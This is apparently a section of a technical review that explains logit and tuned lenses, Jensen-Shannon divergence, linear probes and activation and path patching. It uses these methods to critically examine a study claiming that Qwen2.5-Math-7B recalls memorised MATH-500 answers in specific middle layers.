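The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's format into the final layer's, and $b_\ell$ approximates what later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues train both to reproduce the model's own final prediction rather than the correct answer, so training doesn't push the correction to learn mathematics that the model doesn't know. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better.

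More recent work mostly confirms the logit lens's weakness in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes its top predictions there as hard to trust. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced it with a tuned lens on 100 yes/no questions and found little sign that the switch changed the results, but the check was exploratory and used a single training run.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the lens with Patchscopes, a method that has the model decode an internal state. The methods agreed on about 75 per cent of 8,864 reasoning steps. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the state consistent with the answer and the lens did not. The lens therefore seems more likely to miss an answer than to falsely detect one.

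Layer 19 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is about two thirds of the way through the model, past the layers where readings are least reliable. A signal there is probably real, but the lens can't show where it came from. As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, a reading shows what information a state contains, not whether the model uses it.

### Question 42 and the other cases

Yan and colleagues' main example is question 42 of MATH-500. The task is to find a + b, where a < x < b is the solution of −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8. Halving every part gives −2 < x − 1 < 4, and adding 1 gives −1 < x < 5, so the sum is 4. The model correctly answered 4 on one attempt and answered 3 on another, and Yan and colleagues compared the lens readings from the two.

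In the successful run, the MLP at layer 19 gave a "precursor signal". The probability then dropped at layers 21 and 22, the MLP at layer 23 pushed strongly towards "4", and the residual stream stayed on "4" until the output. In the failed run, the signal at layer 19 was weaker. The MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still pushed towards "4", but the residual stream drifted to "3".

They conclude from this pair that the MLPs hold the memorised answer permanently and supply it even when the model is about to write something else. In their account, whether that answer reaches the output depends on the strength of the signal from the anchor layers.

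The lens readings can't establish that last step, because they only record what happened in the two runs. The weaker signal at layer 19 may have caused the failure, or both may have followed from the different text the model had written by then.

The dip at layers 21 and 22 is also ambiguous. The network may have reduced its support for "4", or it may have held the information in a form that the output matrix decodes poorly. Yan and colleagues favour the second explanation because their JSD measurements peak at the same depth. A tuned lens could check this. If the dip disappeared, the information was still present at those layers. Researchers might need to train only one such lens, since Belrose and colleagues found that corrections learned on a base model (LLaMA 13B) worked nearly as well on a fine-tuned version of it (Vicuna 13B).

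Yan and colleagues give five more examples, two of them from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table lists the lens pattern for all six, and its last column shows where the answer already appears in the question or in the printed correct solution.

| Model | Question | Answer | Lens pattern | Earlier appearance of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42: find a + b | 4 | peak at 19, dip at 21–22, rise at 23 | "−1 + 5 = 4", then the program's output |
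| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 77: solve 2⁸ = 4ˣ | 4 | peak at 18–20, dip, rise at 23 | in the question, then "8/2 = 4" |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 141: most pencils left over from three equal bags | 2 | peak at 18–20, dip, rise at 23 | "3 − 1 = 2", then the program's output |
| Qwen3-8B | 19: smallest a for which a cubic has only real roots | 3 | peak, dip, rise | "a ≥ 3" |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65: 1 to an enormous power | 1 | last few layers only | in the question |
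| OLMo2-7B | 332: minimum of (x + y)(y + z) | 2 | last few layers only | "2 · 1 = 2" |

In both correct and incorrect runs of Llama and OLMo, the answer's probability stays negligible through most of the network and rises only near the end. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that these models have no recall circuit.

This comparison is weak evidence because the Llama and OLMo examples use different problems from the Qwen ones, so either the model or the problem could explain the difference. The lens also works better on some model families than others, and in nostalgebraist's example it showed a word only in late layers, although the network had carried it all along. Even in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the decisive rise comes at layer 23, only the fifth from the end.

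Qwen3-8B also complicates the argument. Yan and colleagues describe its lens pattern as identical to that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and take this as a sign that the whole Qwen family shares the mechanism. Yet their partial-prompt test found weaker signs of recall in Qwen3-8B, and when they copied internal states between its base and tuned versions, the results resembled those for Llama and OLMo. If a model with little activated recall shows the full pattern, the pattern may reflect how Qwen models produce any number, whether recalled or computed.

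OLMo's solution sets x = y = 1 and z = 0, which breaks the problem's condition, but still reaches the correct answer, 2. According to Yan and colleagues, OLMo has no stored answer to recall, although a correct answer from invalid working would normally suggest recall.

### What the model had already written

The printed solutions to question 42 suggest a simpler source for "4", which Yan and colleagues don't discuss. They don't report the token position at which they took the readings, but the successful run's reading ends in "4" as the output, so it presumably comes from one of the places where the model writes its answer.

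There are three such places in the printed text. The model first writes "a + b = −1 + 5 = 4", then a short Python program whose output it gives as 4, and finally a sentence stating that the value is 4. None of these requires the model to have memorized the answer, because it can add −1 and 5 at the first place and copy the number from a few lines above at the other two.

The failed run also contains a 4. In that run the model writes code immediately, and the code halves the bounds to get −2 and 4. According to a comment in the code, 1 must be added to both sides, but the program adds it only to the lower bound. This leaves a = −1 and b = 4, which the model correctly adds to get 3.

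To produce that 3, the network has to bring the value of b to the position where it is writing. An MLP that favours "4" at this point could therefore be registering a number the calculation needs. Something similar happens in models trained to reason in internal states instead of text. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that attention in these models carries one of the numbers to the answer position, apparently by copying it directly, and that the late layers there combine it with an intermediate result.

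The same explanation covers the weaker signal at layer 19. In the successful run, the preceding text gives either 4 as the sum or the two numbers that add up to it. In the failed run, 4 appears only as one of the numbers to add, and the text leads to a sum of 3. Support for "4" should therefore be weaker in the failed run whether or not the model has memorised the problem. The failed run's final answer also follows from its faulty program, so the written working seems to have determined the output, at least in this run.

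The other Qwen solutions have the same problem, as the table shows. All six answers are single digits, which suits a method that reads one token at a time, but single digits are also the numbers most likely to appear in the working by chance.

The Llama and OLMo solutions also contain their answers in advance, yet the lens shows those answers only in late layers. So having the answer in the text doesn't produce a middle-layer signal in every model, which could count in favour of the recall account. But because the lens works differently across model families, a better test is to compare Qwen on a memorised problem with Qwen on a new one, and Yan and colleagues show no lens readings for new problems.

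### Decoding answers before the reasoning ends

Other researchers have asked how early a model's answer becomes readable during its written reasoning. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the answer from the model's internal state.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied probes to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that depends largely on recalled facts, the probes could read the final answer long before a monitor given only the text could infer it. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80 per cent on MMLU at similar accuracy, compared with up to 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions that need several steps.

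Unlike the layer at which an answer becomes readable, the point in the text at which it does so thus gives a clue to whether the model recalled or calculated it. A recalled answer should be readable from the start, and a calculated one should become readable as the model works through the problem. The clue is imperfect, because a model could also solve an easy problem before it writes anything.

A probe may find the answer only because the model is about to write it, a problem that applies directly to question 42. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that just before a model writes a word, its state must contain what it needs to produce that word.

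They tested this on a synthetic puzzle with several named candidates. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote its answer in the conclusion, their probe identified that answer 18 per cent of the time, which is chance level. Accuracy rose to 39 per cent four tokens before the answer and 86 per cent one token before.

Han and colleagues then examined the model's internal states just before it named a wrong candidate on its way to the right answer. A probe trained to predict that name was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent by chance. Another probe, trained on the same states to predict the final answer, was right 22 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent by chance. The states therefore encoded the next name but contained little detectable information about the final answer. The next name was already readable at layer 20 of 32, a depth comparable to layer 19 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.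 A signal in the middle layers can therefore reflect the next word even in a made-up puzzle, where the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

On MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B, however, Han and colleagues found the final answer much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. Before the model had mentioned any option letter, the probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points. The two experiments differ in model, task and type of probe, so it's unclear what reversed the result.

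In the second experiment, Qwen3-8B got 102 questions wrong. On those questions, the probe gave the model's own wrong answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct one 12 per cent. The failed run, in which internal states favoured the correct answer while the model wrote another, is therefore not typical.

Correct answers do occur inside failed runs, and not only through recall. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) took internal states from written solutions to GSM8K problems and inserted them into a prompt that asked only for the answer. According to a summary in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), states from solutions that reached a wrong answer could still lead the model to the right one. The model may have remembered the answer, or it may have done enough correct work before making a mistake.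 Even if a "4" inside the failed run of question 42 stands for the correct answer, it could have come from either recall or reasoning.

### Readings that could separate recall from calculation

The most useful change would be to apply the lens before the model has written any of its solution, when a "4" can't come from the working. Right after the problem, the lens would show the next token, which is an ordinary opening word such as "To". Researchers could add "The answer is" after the problem and apply the lens there.

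Researchers could also train a probe on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one for yes/no questions. The method averages the internal states that precede "yes" answers and those that precede "no" answers, then scores new questions along the direction between the two averages. A probe for numerical answers would need more categories and many problems for each.

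An early "4" could still come from quick calculation, so the same test should include altered numbers. One example is −6 < 2(x − 1) < 12, where the solution is −2 < x < 7, the sum is 5, and no 4 appears in the problem or in the usual working. If the MLP at layer 23 still favoured "4", the most likely source would be a stored answer. If it favoured "5", with the same peak and dip before it, the pattern would be part of how the model produces numbers in general. If the model answered 5 without the pattern, that would support Yan and colleagues' account. The test is practical because Shao and colleagues found that the model usually answers correctly when the numbers are changed.

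A few examples can't settle the matter in any case. Yan and colleagues show lens readings for three questions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a failed run for only one, while one of their later experiments counts 128 wrong-to-right problems in MATH-500. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used a tuned lens to measure how late in the network each prediction settled, across several models and datasets. Wrong answers tended to settle later, with 97 per cent of the correlations positive, but 80 per cent of them were below 0.3. A weaker early signal in one failed run may reflect this slight tendency, or just chance.

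Researchers would instead need to run the lens on every wrong-to-right problem, on always-right problems of similar difficulty and on new problems. They would need to take each reading at a stated position, before the answer appears in the text, and could then report how often the pattern occurs in each group. If it were equally common on new problems that the model solves, it could not be a sign of recall.

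## Measuring divergence between layers and between groups of problems

The logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but the readings above tracked only the answer token. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the distance between two whole distributions as a single number. Yan and colleagues use it to find the layers they believe training changed most. They then use two other measurements to find where the network begins to process wrong-to-right problems differently from always-right ones.

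### KL divergence and JSD

JSD builds on an older measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same, and it grows as $q$ assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

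Suppose $p$ gives the tokens "3", "4" and "5" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and $q$ gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Then KL(p‖q) is 0.7 × ln 7 + 0.2 × ln 0.25 + 0.1 × ln 1, or about 1.08 nats. KL(q‖p) is about 0.91 nats, so the result depends on which distribution comes first.

JSD removes this dependence by comparing both distributions with their average, $m$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

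In the example, $m$ is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The two KL terms are about 0.21 and 0.24, so the JSD is about 0.22 nats. Its maximum is ln 2 (about 0.69), which it reaches when the two distributions have no tokens in common.

This maximum is useful because networks often give a token almost no probability. If $q$ gave "3" a probability of one in a million and "4" a probability of 0.9, KL(p‖q) would rise from 1.08 to about 9.1, while the JSD would rise only from 0.22 to 0.36. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose JSD partly for this reason in *Attributing Response to Context*, arguing that one can't use an unbounded score to compare the change at layer 7 with the change at layer 28.

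However, JSD doesn't show which tokens' probabilities changed. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, moving 0.04 from the first to the second gives a JSD of about 0.001. Moving 0.04 from the fourth to the third gives about 0.010, although this change has less effect on what the model is likely to write. In a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, a high JSD can come partly from changes among tokens that the model would almost never choose.

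### Two measurements with the same name

Yan and colleagues introduce JSD to compare the lens reading after a given layer with the model's final output. In the example, $p$ could be the reading after layer 15 and $q$ the final output, and the score of 0.22 would reflect how the later layers change the prediction from "3" to "4". The score after the last layer is always zero because the two distributions are identical. A high score suggests that much computation remains, but a layer would also score high if the lens decoded its format badly.

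The JSD results that Yan and colleagues discuss come from a different measurement, in which they damage one weight matrix in an MLP and use JSD to measure how far the resulting distribution moves. A high score at layer 21 in the first measurement means that later layers still change the distribution a lot, whereas in the second it means that the output depends heavily on the damaged matrix in layer 21. Their introduction also treats high JSD as a sign of large weight changes, but neither measurement tracks those.

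The second measurement follows work led by Ruizhe Li, who also worked on the recall study. Li and colleagues studied models that answer questions from supplied documents, to find which sentence an answer depends on. They removed one sentence at a time, recalculated the probabilities for the same answer and added up the JSD over its tokens. When a model answered "A mosquito has two wings", removing the key sentence affected the word "two" most. They then read the output of each attention head and MLP through the logit lens, with and without that sentence, to find the components that depended on it.

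Li and colleagues also checked these scores by intervening on the model. Masking the ten highest-scoring attention heads changed the output more than masking ten random heads, with an average JSD of 2.23 against 1.53. These figures exceed 0.69 because they are sums over many tokens. Switching off high-scoring components in a smaller Qwen model also tended to make it worse at identifying the right sentence.

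Li and colleagues removed a sentence from the input without changing the weights, so any difference between the two runs came from the missing sentence. This is an advantage over the later version by Yan and colleagues, who change the weights instead. A large difference in their method shows that the network needs the matrix for something, which could be recalling an answer, adding two numbers or closing a bracket.

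### What happens when a matrix is replaced

Yan and colleagues test the three weight matrices of an MLP one at a time. To test $W_{\text{up}}$, which produces the candidate features, or $W_{\text{gate}}$, which filters them, they replace every entry with the matrix's average. To test $W_{\text{down}}$, which produces the block's output, they replace its entries with random numbers, scaled so that the sum of their squares matches that of the original entries.

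The table shows how the scores change from the early layers to the late ones.

| Model | $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$ | $W_{\text{down}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | peak at layers 21–22, then decline | rises to a high plateau |
| Qwen3-8B | peak at layer 33, then decline | stays high |
| Llama3.1-8B | steady rise | steady rise |
| OLMo2-7B | steady rise | steady rise |

Yan and colleagues describe $W_{\text{up}}$ as a vault of information and $W_{\text{gate}}$ as its selector. They take the peak at layers 21 and 22 as the point where the model finishes adding memorised features. Because the score for $W_{\text{down}}$ stays high afterwards, they conclude that these layers permanently rotate the internal state into a new format, and therefore call them adapters.

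The way they damaged the matrices could explain much of this difference. A trained weight matrix usually has positive and negative entries that nearly cancel, so their average is close to zero. Replacing $W_{\text{up}}$ with that average makes all the candidates close to zero, and the MLP then adds almost nothing. Replacing $W_{\text{gate}}$ has nearly the same effect, because the gate's smooth function gives zero for an input of zero. Both tests would then amount to switching off the whole block, so we would expect their curves to rise and fall together.

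With a random $W_{\text{down}}$, by contrast, the block still runs but writes noise into the residual stream. In a late layer, this noise could change the output a lot even if the original MLP contributed little there, because few layers remain to correct it. The score for $W_{\text{down}}$ could therefore stay high without any rotation of the internal state. Replacing all three matrices in the same way would show whether the curves still differ.

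As with the logit lens, Qwen3-8B shows the pattern despite its weaker signs of recall. However, only two of its 36 layers come after the peak, compared with five or six in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yan and colleagues attribute the peak to how Qwen models that have seen the test problems respond to spurious rewards. Because they compared only two Qwen models with two from other families, the peak could as easily be a property of Qwen models in general.

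### Importance is different from change

Yan and colleagues call the peak the place of greatest "parametric change", meaning that training altered the weights most there. The test can't show this, because it uses only the tuned model. They state that they ran their internal measurements on the tuned models unless they note otherwise, and they report no base-model run of this test. Suppose that damaging $W_{\text{up}}$ in layer 21 of the tuned model gives a JSD of 0.3. If the same damage to the base model also gives 0.3, training hasn't changed how much the matrix matters. If it gives 0.1, training has made the matrix more important.

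There is also a more direct way to find out where the weights changed. Yan and colleagues had both models, so they could subtract the base model's weights from the tuned model's and report the size of the difference at each layer:

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{\lVert W_\ell^{\text{tuned}} - W_\ell^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert W_\ell^{\text{base}} \rVert}$$

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. A large $\Delta_\ell$ would show where training changed the weights, and repeating the damage test on both models would show whether the change mattered.

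Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, ran a before-and-after comparison of this kind. They tested four Qwen models of about seven billion parameters: a base model, an instruction-tuned one, one trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and one trained with RLVR. For every layer in each model, they set all the weights in that layer alone to zero and measured the model's accuracy. In all four, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 fell sharply without layer 23, and less sharply without the layers near it. Llama models depended most on layers 15 and 18, both before and after further training.

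These results suggest that the late-middle layers of Qwen models were already important before reinforcement learning. An example from Nepal and colleagues suggests that one of them, layer 23, contributes to arithmetic. The base model had to work out how long it takes to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages per minute. The intact model correctly divided 120 by 0.4 to get 300. With layer 23 removed, it set up the same division in fluent English but gave the result as 2,400. Layer 23 is also where the lens readings for question 42 showed the MLP pushing towards "4".

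Removing the most important layers cut accuracy in mathematics by 60 to 80 per cent, but no single layer was critical for TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the largest drops were between 10 and 30 per cent. If Qwen's late-middle layers mainly retrieved stored content, one might expect trivia to depend on them too. This is only weak evidence against recall, because a memorised solution to a mathematics problem may work differently from a memorised fact.

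Three of the four models derive from the general Qwen2.5-7B. The one trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the finding also extends to the mathematics model. But Nepal and colleagues removed whole layers and measured accuracy, and they didn't test a model trained on spurious rewards. Their results make it likely, but don't prove, that a JSD peak near layer 22 would also appear in the base model.

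Even if the weights did change most at layers 21 and 22, the change might be unrelated to memorised answers. According to *The Path Not Taken*, a study of weight changes under RLVR, updates to a given pretrained model occur in much the same regions regardless of the dataset or training recipe. To link a change to recall, researchers would also need to compare the model with one tuned on correct rewards.

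A model can improve even when a before-and-after comparison finds almost no change across its layers. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) trained probes to detect arithmetic errors from a model's internal states at successive stages of RLVR. The probes' accuracy stayed the same, within noise, at 16 of the 17 layers, although the model's first attempts became more accurate. The study covered only one kind of information in one setting, so it doesn't rule out a change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

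### The separation force

To find where the network starts to treat the two groups of problems differently, Yan and colleagues describe its layers as moments in time. A computer can follow a moving object by taking its position, adding the distance it covers in a short time step, and repeating this. A transformer does something similar, because each layer adds an update to the residual stream. A neural differential equation describes this movement as continuous, with a small network $f_\phi$ that gives the velocity at any point:

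$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f_\phi(h, t)$$

Here $h$ is the internal state and $t$ corresponds to depth in the network. Yan and colleagues trained $f_\phi$, a network with two layers, to approximate the real updates between the layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then defined the separation force as the length of the difference between the velocities for the two groups:

$$\text{separation force} = \left\lVert \frac{dh_{\text{wrong-to-right}}}{dt} - \frac{dh_{\text{always-right}}}{dt} \right\rVert$$

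Despite its name, this measure is a difference between velocities, or how much a layer's update for one group of problems differs from its update for the other. A separate measure, called the velocity difference, is the length of one update minus the length of the other.

Suppose a layer adds (3, 4) for wrong-to-right problems and (4, 3) for always-right ones. Both updates have length 5, so the velocity difference is zero, but they point in different directions, so the separation force is about 1.4. If the layer instead adds (6, 8) and (3, 4), the updates differ only in length, and the velocity difference and separation force are both 5.

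The separation force peaked at layers 18 to 20, while the velocity difference was smallest at layer 19 and grew in later layers. Yan and colleagues conclude that the anchor layers steer wrong-to-right problems towards recall, and that later layers amplify the signal without changing its direction much. But as the second example shows, the separation force also depends on the lengths of the updates, and it can never be smaller than the velocity difference. Measuring the angle between the updates would separate direction from length.

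The differential equation adds little to the evidence, because researchers could subtract the recorded updates for the two groups directly, without fitting a second network that only approximates them. The measurement also lacks a baseline. If layers 18 to 20 make unusually large or varied updates for every problem, any two groups could differ most there. Researchers could check this by splitting the always-right problems into two random halves and calculating the separation force between them. If that force also peaked at layers 18 to 20, the original peak would be weak evidence of recall.

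### The linear probe and problem difficulty

Yan and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the two groups apart. Each probe multiplies each of the 3,584 numbers in the residual stream by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. They rated the probes by AUC, the chance that a random problem from one group scores higher than a random problem from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probe at layer 20 had the highest AUC.

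This validation uses the same group labels and largely the same information as the separation force, although the paper presents it as independent. The residual stream is the running total of the updates, so if the two groups' updates differ most at layers 18 to 20, the totals will probably be easiest to tell apart soon afterwards.

A probe can also succeed by chance. With 3,584 weights and only 128 wrong-to-right problems in MATH-500, it could probably separate its training problems even if their labels were random. Its score therefore means little unless it comes from problems left out of training, and Yan and colleagues don't describe how they divided the problems. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) took more care, fixing the probe's settings in advance and reporting accuracy on held-out problems at every layer instead of picking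 the best layer afterwards.

Even a sound probe may have learned to detect difficulty. The discussion of sorting used five kinds of problem, which the models solve between 10 and 90 per cent of the time and on which training has no effect. A probe based only on how often the model solves each problem would separate the supposedly recalled problems from the supposedly reasoned ones with an AUC of about 0.78. No problem in this example has changed from reasoning to recall, so the whole difference comes from the sorting.

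Before a model starts writing, its internal states already carry some information about whether it will solve a problem. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on these states in several models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe predicted success on mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for a predictor that used only the words in the question and 0.67 for one that used only its length. Another probe ranked competition problems by their difficulty for human students with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

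The separation force has the same problem. If one group is harder than the other and the network represents difficulty in its internal states, some layers must write that difference into the residual stream. The updates for the two groups would diverge at those layers, making the groups easier for a probe to separate. The pattern that Yan and colleagues found at layers 18 to 20 would be expected if those layers represented difficulty, though Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't set out to test this.

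A later result from Yan and colleagues suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. They use a probe at layer 19 to decide when to intervene in the model, and it did not trigger on any of the 100 LiveMathBench problems. Most of these are hard for the model, so a probe that had learned only difficulty should have triggered on many of them. But the result depends on the probe's threshold, and the probe could also have learned the style of MATH-500 problems.

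A better test would match the groups by difficulty. Researchers could take problems that the base model solves equally often and compare those it can complete from their opening words with those it can't. If a probe still separated the two sets, difficulty could not be the reason. Researchers can also track difficulty through training. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained separate difficulty probes at successive stages of GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smaller version of the model.

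The base model would also be a useful control. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), a study of a small transformer trained on arithmetic, found that probes could read some quantities nearly as well before training as after. If a probe could already separate the two groups at layer 20 of the base model, training on spurious rewards would not have created the separation. It could still reflect stored answers, since Yan and colleagues argue that the base model already had them, but it would not be evidence that training created a new route to those answers.

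Yan and colleagues accept that the groups can differ for reasons other than recall. When they reset layers of the tuned model, the two groups in LiveMathBench also responded differently. They attribute this to "distributional differences" because the benchmark is supposed to be free of leaks. The groups in MATH-500 may differ in the same ways. Calculating the separation force and training the probe on LiveMathBench's two groups would show how well such differences can separate problems without recall.

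## Copying internal states between models: activation and path patching

Lens readings and probes record what happens inside a network, but they can't show whether the model uses the signals they find. Patching tests this better by changing an internal state and checking whether the answer changes. Yan and colleagues base much of their claim about layers 18 to 20 on a patching experiment, in which they copied internal states from the tuned model into the base model and measured how much of the tuned model's accuracy the base model gained.

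### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching needs a source run, which supplies a state, and a target run, which receives it. Suppose the source prompt is "2 + 2 =" and the target prompt is "3 + 2 =". The researcher then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the residual stream at the last token after some layer, say layer 15.
2. Run the model on the target prompt and note its normal answer, 5.
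3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the state at the last token after layer 15 with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.
4. Compare the new answer with the normal one.

If the answer changes from 5 to 4, the copied state carried enough information to determine it. If the answer stays at 5, the later layers must still be getting information from elsewhere, such as through attention to the "3". Repeating the procedure at every layer shows the depth at which the information reaches the last token. But patching can't show whether the model calculated 2 + 2 or remembered the answer, because the patch would work equally well in either case.

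In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda credit the technique to Vig and colleagues (2020) and Meng and colleagues (2022), and list causal tracing among its other names. In Meng and colleagues' version, both runs use the same factual sentence. They added noise to the sentence's subject so that the model could no longer complete it correctly, then restored the original states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. MLPs in the middle layers had a large effect, which is one reason researchers often describe these blocks as a store of facts.

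The result also depends on how researchers measure the change. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules given in a prompt, used two measures for questions with the possible answers A and B. The first was whether the patch flipped the answer, but a flip counted only if A and B together kept at least 30 per cent of the probability. Without this condition, a patch that wrecked the prediction could count as a success. The second was the logit of A minus the logit of B. If this difference is normally −2, is 3 in the source run and becomes 1 after the patch, the patch has moved it three fifths of the way to the source value.

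Zhang and Nanda found that a measure based on probability can miss components that work against the right answer, and that patching several neighbouring layers together makes an effect look more sharply localised than patching one layer at a time. Yan and colleagues use accuracy, which is coarser than logits or probabilities. If a patch raises the right token's probability from 5 to 45 per cent but another token still has 55 per cent, the answer under greedy decoding stays wrong and accuracy does not change.

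### Path patching and the connections between layers

When the MLP at layer 19 adds its vector to the residual stream, the vector becomes part of the input to every later attention block and MLP, and to the model's output step. Activation patching at layer 19 therefore changes the input to all of them. Path patching limits the change to a chosen receiver.

Suppose the receiver is the MLP at layer 23. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can take out one contribution and put in another:

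$$x'_{23} = x_{23} - m_{19}^{\text{target}} + m_{19}^{\text{source}}$$

Here $x_{23}$ is the state that the layer-23 MLP reads in the target run, and $m_{19}$ is the output of the layer-19 MLP in each run. The researcher calculates what the layer-23 MLP would produce from $x'_{23}$ and inserts that output into the target run. The components between the two MLPs keep their original outputs, so any change in the answer must have passed through the direct connection from layer 19 to layer 23.

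Wang and colleagues (2022) used path patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023) turned path patching into a general method for testing claims about which paths through a network matter.

The recall account is a claim of this sort because it depends on a connection between the anchor layers and the adapter layers. Suppose copying the output of the MLP at layer 19 raised accuracy from 40 to 61 per cent. If changing only what the MLPs at layers 21 to 23 received from that MLP raised accuracy to 58 per cent, most of the effect would run through the supposed adapters. If accuracy rose only to 42 per cent, layer 19 would be influencing the answer by some other route.

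### Patching from a tuned model into its base model

Researchers who have two versions of a model can keep the prompt the same and vary the weights instead. They run both models on that prompt, then replace a component's output in the base model's run with the same component's output from the specialised model. *Weight Patching* (2026) calls this cross-model activation patching.

A recovery score expresses the effect as a share of the gap between the models:

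$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{base}}{\text{tuned} - \text{base}}$$

If the base model solves 40 per cent of a set of problems, the tuned model 70 per cent and the patched base model 61 per cent, the score is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. A score of zero means the patch made no difference. The score is negative if the patch lowers accuracy, so an accuracy of 25 per cent would give −0.5.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) shows a simple way to run such an experiment. The study gave the base and tuned models the same prompts, each paired with one reply that human annotators preferred and one that they did not. It then replaced one layer's states in one model with those from the other and recalculated how much more probable the preferred reply was. Neither model generated any text, so their states differed only because their weights did. A researcher could test question 42 the same way by giving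 both models a fixed text and comparing the probabilities of "4" and "3".

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, in which a model reads what each box contains and then names the contents of one. Models fine-tuned on arithmetic were better at this than their base model. Prakash and colleagues copied states between the models and traced the improvement to a circuit that the base model already had and that fine-tuning had strengthened. The prompt contains the answer, so the model has nothing to recall from training. A base model can therefore improve when it receives a tuned model's states even if neither has memorised the answer.

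A high patching score doesn't show that training changed the patched layer. Suppose a network is simplified to single numbers, and one MLP always adds a quarter of its input to that input. In the base model the input is 8, so the MLP adds 2, making 10. In the tuned model, changes in earlier layers raise the input to 12, so the MLP adds 3, making 15. Copying the 3 into the base model gives 8 + 3 = 11, which closes a fifth of the gap between 10 and 15, even though the MLP's weights are the same in both models.

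According to *Weight Patching*, activation patching identifies where information becomes causally effective while the model is running, which may be a point where the network routes or gathers signals. To look for the source of a behaviour, the study copies weights instead of states. If the tuned model's MLPs at layers 18 to 20 improve the base model, they may be passing on a change that training made much earlier in the network.

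### Which states Yan and colleagues copied

Yan and colleagues describe their experiment in two incompatible ways. In the preliminaries, they say they swap states between wrong-to-right problems and always-right problems and look for layers that "restore the memorized output in the stable context". They also say, when describing the experimental setting, that all their internal measurements contrast these two groups. In the results, however, they say they replaced the base model's states with the tuned model's at specific layers and measured how much accuracy recovered. They describe the OLMo results the same way in the appendix.

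The results most likely rest on copying from the tuned model to the base model. Both passages that report findings describe that procedure, and a recovery of accuracy makes little sense for the other one. An always-right problem has no lost accuracy to recover. If a state from a problem whose answer is 4 went into a problem whose answer is 7, and it carried the answer with it, the model would write 4 and be wrong. (That would be an interesting experiment in its own right, though a calculated 4 would transfer as easily as a remembered one.)

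The procedure also doesn't appear to be path patching in the strict sense. Yan and colleagues correctly define path patching in the preliminaries as a test of particular connections, such as the one from a layer's output to the final logits. In the results, they call the experiment activation patching and name only the layers and components whose states they replaced, not a component that receives the change. A replaced MLP output would then reach everything downstream. They cite Meng and colleagues for path patching, but the causal tracing in that work is a form of activation patching. The experiment can therefore suggest that certain MLPs affect the answer, but it doesn't test the proposed link between anchor and adapter layers.

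The paper also doesn't specify what text the models were processing when the researchers copied the states. A solution to a MATH-500 problem can run to hundreds of tokens, and the base and tuned models would normally write different solutions. The table shows three ways of handling this and what the copied states could contain in each case.

| Text that the tuned model has processed | What its states could contain |
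|---|---|
| The problem alone | a stored answer, a choice of method or the result of a quick calculation |
| The problem and the patched model's solution so far | all of these, and anything that follows from the working |
| The problem and the tuned model's own finished solution | the answer that it has just written |

Only the top row uses states from before the written working. Recovery in the bottom row would almost inevitably be high, because the researchers would be copying the tuned model's result into the base model.

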